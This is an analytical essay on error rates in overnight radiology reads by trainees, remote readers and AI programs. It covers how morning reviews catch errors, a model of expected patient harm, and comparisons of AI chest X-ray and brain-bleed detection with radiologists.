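Rest probably helps, but the lighter load can't fully explain the difference. The fellows in Arizona also had less to read per hour at night, according to Patient Safety Solutions. They still made more errors then, despite having at least 11 hours off before each shift. In Shanghai, the first half of the night was as busy as the first half of the day, at about 30 reports an hour, but seniors corrected fewer of the night reports.

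The reviewers may have tired too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In Arizona a senior radiologist did the second read the following day, but in Shanghai the senior radiologist worked through the night and checked each report before it went out. Suppose the juniors make errors on 25% of reports by day and 30% at night, and the seniors correct all of them by day but only 73% at night. The correction rate then falls from 25% to 22%, even though the juniors are less accurate and many more errors go uncorrected. Nobody measured the seniors' accuracy, so a low correction rate at night could mean that the juniors made few errors or that the seniors missed many.

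Dean and colleagues found no significant effect of the hour in Nottingham either, but their 993 scans were too few to rule one out. A study needs about 3,800 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3%. A children's radiology study that Aquino and colleagues cite is harder to dismiss. In that study, the 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift had the most scans but the fewest reads that reviewers flagged as worth learning from. The most flagged reads came between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. Some people naturally stay alert late and adapt better to night work, so who works at night may matter as well as the hour.

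Trainees' overnight reports do not seem to need more significant corrections as trainees work more nights in a row. In *Resident-faculty overnight discrepancy rates as a function of number of consecutive nights*, Peterson, Moore and colleagues expected corrections to increase over consecutive nights when American trainees were allowed to work seven in a row instead of six, but they found no trend in 8,488 reports. The estimated chance of a significant correction was 2.17% on Monday, 2.35% on Thursday and 2.05% on Friday. In other industries, the risk of an accident or similar incident was 36% higher on the fourth consecutive night than on the first, according to research that Patient Safety Solutions cites.

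### Type of scan

The type of scan can affect the discrepancy rate much more than the hour of the read. *Overnight radiology resident discrepancies at a large pediatric hospital* (Dinh, Yazdani and colleagues, 2022) covered 21,560 preliminary reads by 39 trainees over a year. Senior radiologists recorded a major discrepancy in 1.01% of reads overall, but in 11.22% of MRI reads and 0.56% of ultrasound reads.

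Two of the other studies contain enough detail to work out the same breakdown.

| Type of scan | Ruutiainen and colleagues: trainees | Dinh and colleagues: trainees, children's hospital | Pfeifer and Dinh: remote specialists, children's hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.4% | 0.91% | 1.0% |
| Ultrasound | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.9% |
| CT | 2.3% | 1.82% | 1.9% |
| MRI | None in the study | 11.22% | 2.9% |

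The rate for CT is about 2% in all three, and the rate for X-rays is 1% or less. The MRI rate is the outlier, and it is based on relatively few scans. MRI cannot have made up more than about 4% of the trainees' reads, because a larger share would have pushed the overall rate above 1.01% even if every other scan had been an ultrasound. Trainees therefore had little practice with overnight MRI, and the few scans they read may have been unusually difficult. At the hospital that Pfeifer and Dinh studied, doctors could get an MRI overnight only in an emergency.

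The remote specialists did better than the trainees on MRI, with 3 serious changes in 104 scans. Although that number is small, the top of its margin of error, about 8%, is still below the trainees' rate. Specialist training is a plausible reason, as is a difference in how strictly the two hospitals' senior radiologists graded, which nobody has tested.

Among CT scans, discrepancies are most common in those of the abdomen. In Pondicherry, Vijayakumar and colleagues found discrepancies of some kind in 17% of abdominal scans, compared with 14% overall. In Pfeifer and Dinh's study of remote specialists, serious changes were also more common on abdominal CT (3.1%) than on head CT (1.6%).

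Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, studied how often trainees misread scans at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. Doctors phoned the trainee on call with a question about a patient's abdomen, and the trainee looked at the scan and answered. The researchers compared the answers for 1,132 patients with the final report and with what happened afterwards, including surgery. The trainees got an important finding wrong in 30 patients, or 2.6%.

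But only 359 of the 1,132 patients had a dangerous condition that the trainees could miss, and among them the miss rate was 8.4%. The trainees missed 14 of 222 cases of active bleeding, 10 of 52 blocked bowels and 6 of 77 ruptured organs. The man who came in at 3 a.m. with a hole in his gut would belong to the last group. If his doctors knew only the 2.6% figure, they would underestimate the chance that the preliminary read had missed his condition by a factor of about three.

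Many scans show nothing dangerous and give the reader little to miss, which affects every rate in this section and makes hospitals hard to compare. If a hospital scans more people who turn out to be well, its discrepancy rate will tend to fall even if its readers' skill hasn't changed.

### Training and experience

More experienced readers do not reliably have fewer discrepancies. In Incheon, first-year trainees had discrepancies of any kind in 5.3% of patients, second-years in 8.3% and third-years in 3.4%. The drop from second to third year looks like learning, and the first-years' rate was probably lower than the second-years' because a senior trainee helped them with 77 of their 187 cases. In Dinh and colleagues' study, trainees in their third, fourth and fifth years after medical school had major discrepancy rates of 1.08%, 0.75% and 1.59%. Pfeifer and Dinh's remote specialists had up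 to 29 years of experience, and their discrepancy rates were unrelated to it.

In Shanghai, senior radiologists corrected 31% of the reports by junior radiologists with 13 years of experience and about 22% of those by the least experienced. Wu and colleagues suggest that recent trainees had learned a standard approach, whereas some older colleagues had developed their own habits. Radiologists still doing first reads after 13 years may also be unusual, since others their age had moved on to reviewing. Elsewhere, senior trainees may get the hardest scans, and none of these studies sorted the scans by difficulty well enough to rule that out.

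A radiologist's field of training seems to matter more than how long ago they trained. For *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?*, seven paediatric radiologists from different European centres reviewed 464 on-call scans. They disagreed with 17.4% of the trainees' reports and 36.6% of the general radiologists' reports. They thought the error had direct consequences for the child in 8.9% of the trainees' cases and 23.6% of the general radiologists' cases.

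The reviewers also agreed with all 59 reports by other children's radiologists. Perfect agreement is suspicious because equally good readers often disagree, and the reviewers could see who had written each report. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than reported, but there would be no gap only if the general radiologists were much better than the reviewers thought.

### Distance

The German network allows a fairly direct test of whether radiologists make more mistakes when they can't see the patient or walk over to the scanner, because the same 20 radiologists read in-house and remote scans during the same shifts. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* reports clinically important changes in 335 of 5,509 in-house reads (6.1%) and 98 of 1,700 remote ones (5.8%). Both groups had a similar share of reads by trainees and a similar mix of body parts. Given the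 margin of error, remote reading could be about 1 percentage point worse or 1.6 points better.

The result is more surprising because the radiologists had less information when they read remotely. For their own hospital's patients, they had earlier scans, operation reports and the rest of the record, and could talk to the patient. For other patients, they had a written request and could phone the doctor and technician on site. The researchers had expected this to cause more discrepancies. They cite the view that emergency scans are used to answer a narrow range of questions, for which earlier images are often unnecessary.

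Another possible explanation is that the review failed to catch errors caused by missing records. The morning reviewer worked at the same central hospital, which had no link to the smaller hospitals' image archives. If a radiologist mistook an old, harmless shadow for a new one because the earlier scan was unavailable, the reviewer probably couldn't see that scan either and would have had no reason to object. The study therefore shows that distance did not make the radiologists worse at reading the images in front of them, but it is much weaker evidence that missing records do no harm.

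The researchers also excluded 8.7% of the in-house scans and 1.4% of the remote ones before comparing the two groups. Some of the in-house exclusions were scans that senior doctors had taken during procedures, but 234 were reports that somebody had edited before the morning review, compared with 21 remote reports. The researchers attributed this partly to doctors in the building coming back to the radiologist with comments during the night. Many of those edits may have been corrections. If so, the in-house radiologists' first reports were worse than the 6.1% figure suggests, but their patients had an extra chance of a correction before morning.

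Distance may therefore hinder checking more than it reduces accuracy. A surgeon whose patient looks far sicker than the report suggests can walk down the corridor and ask the radiologist to look again. A doctor in a small hospital can telephone, but that takes more effort, and the doctor may never have met the radiologist.

At Ealing Hospital in west London, in-house radiologists report scans by day and a teleradiology company reports them at night. In *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT*, Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues (2024) checked reports on patients with severe abdominal pain against what surgeons found when they operated, so the check did not depend on a second radiologist. They found major discrepancies in 4 of 40 remote reports (10%) and 7 of 31 in-house reports (23%). Their published figures of 5.6% and 9.9% are lower because they divided both counts by all 71 scans.

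The difference is not statistically significant, and it mixes the effects of distance and time of day. It gives some reassurance that remote readers at night were not dramatically worse than local readers during the day. But the study included only patients who had an operation, so it would miss cases where a radiologist wrongly called a scan normal and the doctors sent the patient home. That kind of error matters most when nobody else looks at the scan.

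Pfeifer and Dinh's 1.6% rate of serious changes in remote reads suggests the same thing, but they had no in-house group to compare it with. On CT alone, the remote specialists' rate was 1.9%, almost the same as the 1.82% Dinh and colleagues report for trainees inside a children's hospital. The similarity could mean that distance cancels out the benefit of specialist training, or only that the two sets of reviewers applied different standards.

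Remote reading can also let radiologists read overnight scans during their own daytime. Patient Safety Solutions describes a small rural American hospital that sent its overnight scans to radiologists in Israel. The radiologists held American licences, and the hospital's doctors could go over the images with them by phone. Based on Arizona's figures, reading at the start of a day shift instead of late at night might avoid two or three errors per 100 abdominal scans, though no one seems to have tested whether this arrangement reduces errors.

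### What changes without a second reader

These results suggest using a hospital's few spare hours of expert time on MRI and abdominal CT, scans outside the first reader's specialty, and scans that came in near the end of a long night. Giving a remote reader the patient's earlier scans would probably improve accuracy more than moving the reader into the building.

By Arizona's figures, replacing a tired radiologist with an AI program as accurate as a rested one would prevent only about one error per 100 scans. The delay that the Rajpurkars describe is a stronger reason for a hospital to want AI at night.

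The rates in these studies do not apply where no one checks the reads, because the readers had people to ask as well as people to correct them. On-call radiologists in the German network could bring in a senior colleague for cases they could not handle, and the first-year trainees in Incheon got help with 41% of their cases. The accuracy that the researchers recorded for a first reader was therefore sometimes the accuracy of two people. A clinical officer or a program reading an X-ray alone has no such help.

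First readers in these hospitals also learn from being corrected. In the German hospital, radiologists review difficult cases at the morning meeting, and new trainees hear about the usual night-time mistakes before their first call. A reader who never hears about a mistake may keep making it for years. The 1% to 6% error rates typical of these studies can't be assumed to apply to an isolated reader, and none of the studies offers a way to estimate that reader's rate.

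## What the morning review catches and what harm gets through

Suppose the trainee misses the air and reports the man's scan as normal at 3:30 a.m. The emergency doctor decides the man has a stomach infection, gives him painkillers and sends him home. At 8 a.m. a senior radiologist opens the scan and sees the air. For that to help the man, the radiologist has to tell a doctor, the doctor has to find him and persuade him to come back, and a surgeon has to operate before infection spreads too far.

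The catch rate, *c*, is the chance that people find a serious error and act on it in time to limit the harm. It differs from the recording rate because a phone call can save a patient without anyone recording the error, and an error may be recorded only after it has killed someone.

### Errors that the review caught

In Nottingham, senior radiologists disagreed in some way with 144 of the 993 overnight CT and MRI reports, or 14.5%. Dean and colleagues classed 88 of these discrepancies as minor. Another 38 could have altered the patient's treatment that night but were unlikely to cause lasting harm. The remaining 18, or 1.8% of all scans, were major, meaning the trainee had got something critical wrong that could affect the patient's long-term health. These last two groups make up the 5.6% of scans where correcting the report could alter treatment, or between two and three a night.

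In 45 of those 56 cases, the trainee had not mentioned the finding, and in the other 11 had mentioned it but misjudged it. Omissions are harder for the treating doctor to catch. A doctor who reads about a pocket of fluid that is "probably harmless" can ask for a second look if the patient seems very ill, but has nothing to question if the report leaves the fluid out.

Two years later, Dean and colleagues checked the notes and follow-up scans of the patients with discrepancies and found no documented harm, even among the 18 with major errors. They think the prompt morning review and the alerts to treating doctors may explain this, though their data can't prove it.

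The result is reassuring, but it rests on only 18 cases. If 15% of major errors led to lasting harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 18. One trainee did all the grading alone. The researchers followed up only patients whose error the morning review had found, so if the trainee and the senior radiologist both missed a bleed, nobody checked what became of the patient. The study therefore shows how patients fare only when somebody corrects the error within hours.

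A larger study at Monmouth Medical Center, a community teaching hospital in New Jersey, did find some harm. In *Preliminary radiology resident interpretations versus final attending radiologist interpretations*, Thakral, Wiggins and colleagues (2007) compared the two reads of 11,908 emergency studies over three years. The major discrepancy rate was 2.6%, or 312 cases according to Yee's *Residents' reads reliable, study says*. The most common diagnosis involved was appendicitis, with 21 cases, 17 of which were misses, followed by blood clots in the lung, with 17 cases.

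When the team read the charts of patients with major discrepancies, they judged that 92.8% had suffered no significant effect, 6.9% some negative effect and 0.3% a significant negative effect. If those percentages apply to all 312, about 22 patients were worse off, one of them badly. *Comparison of Preliminary Radiology Resident Interpretations versus Final Attending Interpretations* (Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues, 2005), an earlier conference abstract on the same project, gives slightly worse figures of 8.8% for some negative effect and 0.5% for a significant one. It also explains that the doctors reading the charts judged the effect of a delayed diagnosis. As in Nottingham, the seniors had already caught every error in the sample.

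Thakral and colleagues conclude that relying on trainees' preliminary reads has "no detrimental effect" on the quality of care, although their figures include about 22 patients whose care was worse because of it. More importantly, the hospital relied on the trainees' reads only until the morning review.

### Patients who have already gone home

A correction at 8 a.m. reaches a patient on a ward fairly easily, but many emergency patients have left by then. Emergency doctors in Toronto flagged 28 trainee misreads for Friedman and colleagues. The corrected diagnosis came a median of 4.8 hours after the first one (mean 8.6 hours), and in one case 48 hours after it. By the time the emergency doctor heard about the error, 19 of the 28 patients (68%) had left the department.

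Once the errors were corrected, nine patients had to come into hospital after all, and six needed surgical treatment. In telephone interviews, the doctors said they thought the errors had caused extra pain in five cases, longer hospital stays in seven and increased illness in three, but no deaths and no change in anyone's long-term outcome. Nobody checked these impressions against later records.

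The Toronto patients were easy to find. All 28 answered the phone, 27 had been living at home, and only one needed a translator. At Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, about 16% of patients have no stable housing. According to UCSF's *New Clinical Program*, radiologists there used to call back about 2.7% of the emergency patients who had gone home, or one or two scans a day, and the final read came an average of 30 hours after the first. In July 2022 the hospital put senior radiologists on duty from 5 p.m. to midnight. The wait fell to just over two hours, and discrepancies among patients who had already gone home fell by 55%.

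Gergenti and Olympia (2019), in *Etiology and disposition associated with radiology discrepancies*, traced what happened after such calls at Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Out of 81,201 images from evenings, nights, weekends and holidays, they found 174 patients who had gone home before a senior radiologist changed the report. A physician assistant or nurse practitioner decided how urgent each change was. These staff had no formal training in interpreting scans and did not have to consult an emergency doctor. They told 17 patients to return at once, and 16 did. Five of those needed surgery, including a 13-year-old girl whose MRI, first read as normal, showed a burst appendix. None of the recalled patients died or suffered serious lasting illness.

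The staff told the other 157 patients to see a specialist or their own doctor in due course. Gergenti and Olympia did not examine whether they made an appointment or how they fared.

*Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these studies and covers eight years of CT and MRI scans at Asan Medical Center in Seoul. It found that doctors had contacted 759 of the 171,419 adults in the study (0.4%) after they went home because a senior radiologist had changed the report. The hospital lost track of 73 of them (9.6%). The remaining 686 included 147 (21.4%) who needed to be admitted to hospital and 41 (6.0%) who had what the researchers classed as an adverse outcome. Forty of those 41 had a delayed operation, and one went into intensive care. None died in hospital within 30 days.

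Delay seemed to make hospital admission more likely. Among patients whose final report came more than nine hours after the first, 24.4% were admitted, compared with 17.2% of those whose report came sooner. Son and colleagues suggest that a mild bowel infection, treatable at home if doctors recognise it at once, can turn into a perforation while the patient waits. But the late reports probably came mostly from night-time scans, and people who come to hospital at night may be sicker to begin with. The rate of adverse outcomes was about the same in both groups.

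Messages also fail to get through. In *Analysis of critical report notification from musculoskeletal radiology*, 20% of radiologists' urgent notices about bone and joint scans led to no follow-up, either because the message failed or because the patient declined further tests or treatment. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* cites an analysis of 1,325 American malpractice claims. Communication failures played a part in 23% of the radiology cases, and the radiologists in those cases may have seen the problem.

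A phone call also can't undo a procedure the patient didn't need. *Incidence and predictors of discrepancies in radiology resident interpretations of coronary CT* covers 766 emergency visits in which on-call trainees read CT scans of the heart's arteries. In 82 of them, the trainee and a heart specialist disagreed about whether an artery was seriously narrowed. Fifteen of those patients then had an invasive test in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries. Twelve of the 15 (80%) turned out not to have needed it, compared with 14.4% of patients tested after the two readers had agreed. If the test takes place before the review, the patient has already been exposed to its risks.

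### When nobody looks again

In 2017, inspectors from England's Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, found that Portsmouth Hospitals Trust had more than 26,000 chest X-rays that no radiologist had reported on. HSJ's *Patient deaths and “significant harm” after radiology failings at Portsmouth Hospitals Trust* describes a patient whose X-ray a junior doctor had judged normal in 2014. A year later the patient's family doctor ordered another, and this time a radiologist suspected lung cancer and thought it was already visible on the first. BBC News' *Portsmouth hospital missed lung cancer cases* reports that inspectors found three such patients, all of whom had suffered "significant harm". Junior doctors had complained of doing specialist radiology work without the training for it.

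We can't calculate a rate of harm from three cases among 26,000 X-rays, because inspectors learned of these patients only after their cancers were discovered. But the error in the first patient's case went uncorrected for a year, compared with an average of 8.6 hours for the errors in Toronto.

*Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* (Takayasu, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that giving non-specialists more time would not have solved the problem. At a university hospital in Yokohama, emergency doctors act on their own reading of a CT scan, and two radiologists check every scan on the next working day. The study reviewed 15,347 reports and found 25 patients with a cancer unrelated to the reason for their scan. The emergency doctors had missed nine of these cancers. The radiologists found all nine, and the hospital reached the three patients who had already gone home.

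The researchers then gave the nine scans, mixed with nine from patients without cancer, to ten qualified emergency physicians. The physicians, who were off duty, had three minutes per scan and a summary of the patient's history. Each physician typically found two of the nine cancers, and all ten missed the same three. In a hospital with good emergency doctors and no radiologists, most of these tumours would probably have stayed hidden until they caused symptoms.

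Radiologists miss things too. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers rechecked the scans of 3,316 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Of the 717 who had one, the senior radiologists' reports had missed 60, or about 8%. A second reader with the same overall miss rate would overlook more than 8% of the clots that a trainee had missed, since those are likely to be harder to see.

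### The arithmetic of harm

The expected harm per read, *H*, depends on how often the first reader makes a serious error (*e*), how often somebody catches it in time (*c*) and how much harm it does in each case:

*H* = *e* × [*c* × harm if corrected late + (1 − *c*) × harm if never corrected]

Suppose a trainee reads 10,000 scans and makes serious errors on 2% of them, for 200 errors in total, and the morning review and follow-up phone calls catch 90% of these. Suppose also that an error causes 1 unit of harm on average if nobody corrects it and 0.05 units if somebody corrects it the next morning. The 180 caught errors then cause 180 × 0.05 = 9 units of harm and the 20 missed errors cause 20, for a total of 29 units. If nobody reviewed the scans, the same 200 errors would cause 200 units.

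All these inputs are illustrative. The hospital studies offer some guide to the harm from errors that people correct late, but none measured *c*, because errors that nobody caught don't appear in their data. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Situation | Calculation | Harm per 10,000 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee with morning review | 180 × 0.05 + 20 × 1 | 29 |
| Trainee makes half as many errors | 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 1 | 14.5 |
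| Review comes later, so late correction leaves 0.2 units of harm | 180 × 0.2 + 20 × 1 | 56 |
| Catch rate falls to 73% | 146 × 0.05 + 54 × 1 | 61 |
| No review | 200 × 1 | 200 |

The 73% is based on a reviewer seeing 92% of the errors, as with the lung clots, and doctors acting on 80% of the messages, as with the bone and joint scans. These rates come from different hospitals and different kinds of scan, so 73% is only an example, but it shows how two fairly good steps can double the harm.

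In the first row, more than two-thirds of the harm comes from the 20 errors that the morning review misses, which are also the errors the hospital knows least about. Its records would show at most 180 discrepancies, nearly all with a good outcome. Those records would support the conclusion that trainees are safe enough to read scans alone at night when a review follows in the morning, though managers might reasonably conclude that trainees are safe enough even without the review.

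The low harm that hospitals report from overnight reads therefore depends on both the reader and the review, so it can't justify using an equally accurate AI where no one reviews its work. With these numbers, the AI would cause 29 units of harm if it replaced the trainee and 200 if it worked without review. To cause only 29 without review, it would have to make serious errors on just 0.29% of scans, about a seventh of the trainee's rate.

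The same reasoning applies to human experts. Bruno and colleagues warn that replacing overnight trainees with senior radiologists may make patients less safe, because hospitals that do this generally give up the second read and the specialist's final review. In the example, a senior radiologist who made half as many errors as the trainee but worked without a second reader would cause 100 units of harm. The trainee and the review together would cause less harm if the review caught more than about 53% of the trainee's errors.

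### Would the missed findings have done harm anyway?

One objection is that many missed findings would never have hurt anybody. If so, the 200 units are an exaggeration, and the good outcomes in Nottingham may be due more to luck and biology than to the review.

There is some evidence for this. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, researchers at a large trauma centre used software to search 2,916 head CT scans and found four with bleeding that the original reports had missed. Two of these patients had later scans, which showed that the bleeding had cleared up without anyone noticing it. The other two had no later scan, so nobody knows whether their bleeding cleared up. In Seoul, patients with neurological problems were the most likely to return to the emergency department after a recall (79% did), but only 16% of them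 needed a hospital bed. Son and colleagues think this is because many had small bleeds after a head injury, which usually heal with little treatment.

Doctors may also do more after a correction than the patient needs. Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports* describes 5,834 second reads of scans at the University of Washington for patients arriving from other hospitals. The radiologists disagreed with the first report in 669 cases, and 613 of them led to a change in the patient's care. But the most common change was a longer stay in the emergency department, which doesn't prove the patient benefited.

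The objection lowers the estimate of harm. Suppose only one uncorrected error in five would hurt the patient, so that the average harm from an uncorrected error is 0.2 units instead of 1. Without a review, the trainee's 200 errors then cause 40 units of harm. If the same is true of errors corrected late, their average harm falls to 0.01 units, and the total with a review is 5.8 units. Both totals are a fifth of what they were, so working without a review is still about seven times as harmful as working with one.

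If late correction still leaves 0.05 units of harm, the total with a review is 13, and the ratio falls to about three. It would fall to one only if correcting an error made no difference to the patient. In general, the harm that a review prevents per read is

*e* × *c* × (harm if never corrected − harm if corrected late)

so the objection succeeds only where the two kinds of harm are nearly equal. That may be true of a tiny bleed that heals by itself. It is plainly untrue of the girl with the burst appendix. Among the recalled patients in Seoul with digestive diseases, 39% needed a hospital bed and 11% had an adverse outcome even after the hospital had found the error and phoned them. The man with a hole in his gut belongs with them.

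The follow-up studies can also err in the other direction, because harm is not always recorded in a patient's notes. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* warns that poor documentation leads reviewers to underestimate how often things go wrong, and that the effects of an error can be hard to separate from those of the illness. If a patient with a missed clot dies at home, the death may look like the natural course of a disease. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same set of deceased patients' records twice and found more harmful events the second time. The committee's members also agreed only moderately well on which events were preventable. "No documented harm" in Nottingham could therefore mean that a little harm occurred but nobody recorded it, or that a different hospital treated it.

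For an AI that nobody checks, the most important number is the harm from an error that is never corrected. Researchers can't measure this directly, because no ethical hospital would find a perforated bowel on a scan and withhold the finding to see what happened. The available evidence comes from errors that were missed at first and discovered later, as in Portsmouth. Those cases overstate the average harm, because people rarely go back to an old scan unless the patient has become seriously ill.

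## How accurately AI reads scans, with and without a radiologist behind it

An AI that works without review has to be very accurate to do as little harm as a trainee whose errors a senior radiologist corrects in the morning. With the earlier illustrative numbers, it could make serious errors on only 0.29% of scans. In a 2026 test on emergency chest X-rays, expert graders found serious errors in 5.3% of the best program's reports, so its reports still needed review. But they found serious errors in 13.9% of the reports by the hospital's own radiologists.

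### AI reports and human reports on the same X-rays

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, had five AI models write a report on each chest X-ray from 478 adults who had come to a Seoul hospital's emergency department with fever or symptoms such as breathlessness, a cough or chest pain. Three chest radiologists graded each X-ray's AI reports alongside the one the hospital's doctors had written at the time. The graders could see the X-ray but not who or what had written each report.

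In the table, a serious error is a RADPEER score of 3b, meaning a clinically important error that most radiologists would have avoided. Invented content is anything a single X-ray cannot show, such as a comparison with an earlier image the model never received.

| Source of the report | Serious error | Usable with minor edits at most | Invented content | Clearly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
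| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

The human rate of 13.9% is well above the 1% to 6% typical of overnight reads, but these patients had far more abnormalities to miss. All of them were ill enough for doctors to order a chest CT on the same day, and only 16% of those CTs were normal. The graders also scored every report, so errors were counted even if nobody had complained about them. The hospital's reports were short, as is usual in Korea, with a median of five words, and a radiologist who knows that a CT is coming may not list everything on the X-ray.

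Trainees wrote three-quarters of the human reports, and their rate of serious errors was 13.3%. Specialists wrote the rest during a national strike by junior doctors, when they were covering the emergency department on top of their normal work, and their rate was 15.8%. AIRead did better than either group on the same X-rays.

The paper comes from three institutions, one of which is Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead. The graders worked for the hospital and weren't told the source of each report, which gave some protection against favouring the company's product. That protection was imperfect because the reports looked so different. MedGemma's had a median of 275 words, and one grader consistently marked down its long lists, while AIRead's had a median of ten words, close to the style Korean radiologists are used to. Hiding the source also doesn't prevent bias in the choice of patients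 or rival models, so a test by people with no link to the company would be stronger evidence.

The CT scans provide a check that doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. They showed cloudy patches in the lungs, which can be a sign of pneumonia, in 257 patients. AIRead had reported such patches on the X-rays of 200 of them, and the hospital's radiologists on 156. Among the 221 patients without patches, AIRead raised 65 false alarms and the radiologists 33. AIRead found 44 more patients with patches but also raised 32 more false alarms. That trade-off is good in a hospital where a CT can check the result an hour later. In a clinic, though, a false alarm may mean antibiotics the patient doesn't need, or a day's journey to a hospital.

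One patient had free air in the abdomen, and none of the five models reported it, nor did the hospital's radiologist. Ten patients had miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through both lungs that can be a sign of tuberculosis, and every model and every radiologist missed those too. These numbers are small, and a plain X-ray doesn't always show either finding. But missing every case of free air in a group like this one would raise a program's error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

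Earlier programs compared less well with human readers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI on 500 overnight X-rays from emergency departments that had no radiologist in the building. A teleradiologist had written the preliminary report on each X-ray, and an in-house radiologist had written the final one. Six emergency doctors, who did not know the source of each report, rated the AI's reports about as highly as the in-house radiologists' and clearly above the teleradiologists'. But the AI recognised only 84.8% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 91.5% for the teleradiologists. Of the 164 abnormal X-rays, the AI missed about 25 and the teleradiologists missed about 14.

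The test was a little unfair to the AI, because Huang and colleagues treated the in-house radiologist's final read as the truth, and that radiologist had already seen the teleradiologist's report. Even so, the emergency doctors may have preferred the AI's reports although the AI was less sensitive. Its reports were fuller and followed the hospital's usual format, whereas a teleradiologist might write only "normal". A doctor who isn't a radiologist can judge whether a report is thorough and well organised much more easily than whether it is right.

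### Choosing a program without being able to test it

AIRead's result is weak evidence of how other AI models would perform in a clinic. If a clinic picked one of the five Seoul models at random, its expected rate of serious errors would be 23%, well above the radiologists' 13.9%. The four weaker models are the open-source ones, which a clinic with little money could most easily obtain. One of them, MedVersa, had a serious error rate of 25.9%. Pranav Rajpurkar, who advocates AI first reads at night, helped develop MedVersa, but it is a 2024 research model, so its result is not evidence about the system his company is building.

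Commercial programs vary widely in how many lung cancers they detect. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, describes a study in which researchers ran software from seven manufacturers on the chest X-rays of more than 5,000 patients. The best program detected 77.8% of the lung cancers and the worst detected 20.8%.

Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three programs that look for bleeding in or around the brain. All three had clearance in Europe and the United States, and hospitals around the world were using them. One, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, found 90.3% of the bleeds. The others found 63.6% and 61.4%, and about half of their warnings were false alarms. Their manufacturers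 asked to remain anonymous, so hospitals can't tell from the study which products these were.

A hospital with radiologists can run a new program on old scans and compare its answers with reports the hospital trusts, which Järlevi and colleagues recommend doing before anyone puts a program to use. A clinic without radiologists has no such reports, and clear writing doesn't show that a program is accurate. In the Seoul study, graders thought 88% of Lingshu's reports were clearly written, a higher share than for the radiologists, but Lingshu made three times as many serious errors and missed all nine collapsed lungs.

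### Whether AI and people miss the same things

A second human reader tends to miss the same findings as the first, so a program that missed different ones would be a better check on a radiologist.

The brain-bleed study is detailed enough to show how much the radiologists' misses differed from the AI's. It covered 3,902 emergency head CTs from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, read each scan first, and a specialist read it again within a few days. Neither saw any AI output. The first readers missed 24 bleeds, and the specialists also missed eight of those. The published totals imply the following breakdown for the first readers and Aidoc's program.

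| | Aidoc found the bleed | Aidoc missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader found the bleed | 142 | 10 | 152 |
| First reader missed it | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Total | 159 | 17 | 176 |

The 17 bleeds in the bottom left cell are the reason to use the program, because it flagged them and the first readers missed them. If the first readers had received its warnings and acted on them, they would have found 169 of the 176 bleeds, or 96%, which is as good as the specialists' 95.5%. The warnings would also have come that night instead of days later.

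But the first reader and Aidoc missed seven of the same bleeds, when about two would be expected if their misses were independent. Aidoc missed 29% of the bleeds that the first reader missed and only 7% of those that the first reader found. Many of the bleeds that people missed were thin layers of blood under the top of the skull, which are presumably hard for software to detect too.

The overlap matters even more when the AI reads first and a person checks it. The first readers found 86% of all the bleeds, but only 10 of the 17 (59%) that the program missed. The specialists found 15 of the 17. These numbers are small, but one would expect the first readers to do worse on the bleeds the program missed. In practice, their catch rate could be lower still, because in this comparison they read the scans without first seeing an AI report that called them clear.

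Järlevi and colleagues describe their figure of 96% as an upper limit, because they assume that the radiologist accepts every correct warning and dismisses every false one. Aidoc's program gave 39 false warnings, many of them caused by harmless structures that a radiologist would recognise at once but a nurse or general doctor might not.

The study also can't show how often AI and radiologists all miss the same bleed. The researchers rechecked only the 385 scans that at least one of the five readers, human or software, had flagged, and counted the other 3,517 as free of bleeding. At least one program found each of the eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, but the researchers would have counted any bleed that all five readers missed as a correct negative.

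### AI on the night shift

A commercial AI program for detecting bleeding in the brain was less accurate at night than during the day at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Turkey, even though software doesn't get tired as radiologists do. Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, compared the program with radiologists' reports on 375 brain CTs. The program detected 94.8% of bleeds on the day shift, 93.3% in the evening and 91.4% at night. At night it also wrongly flagged 12.9% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 8.8% by day.

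Damar and colleagues suggest that patients scanned at night are more complicated cases, and that their scans contain more technical flaws, such as blurring from patient movement. If so, these differences may also cause some of the night effect in human readers, and replacing a tired radiologist with a program would not remove that part.

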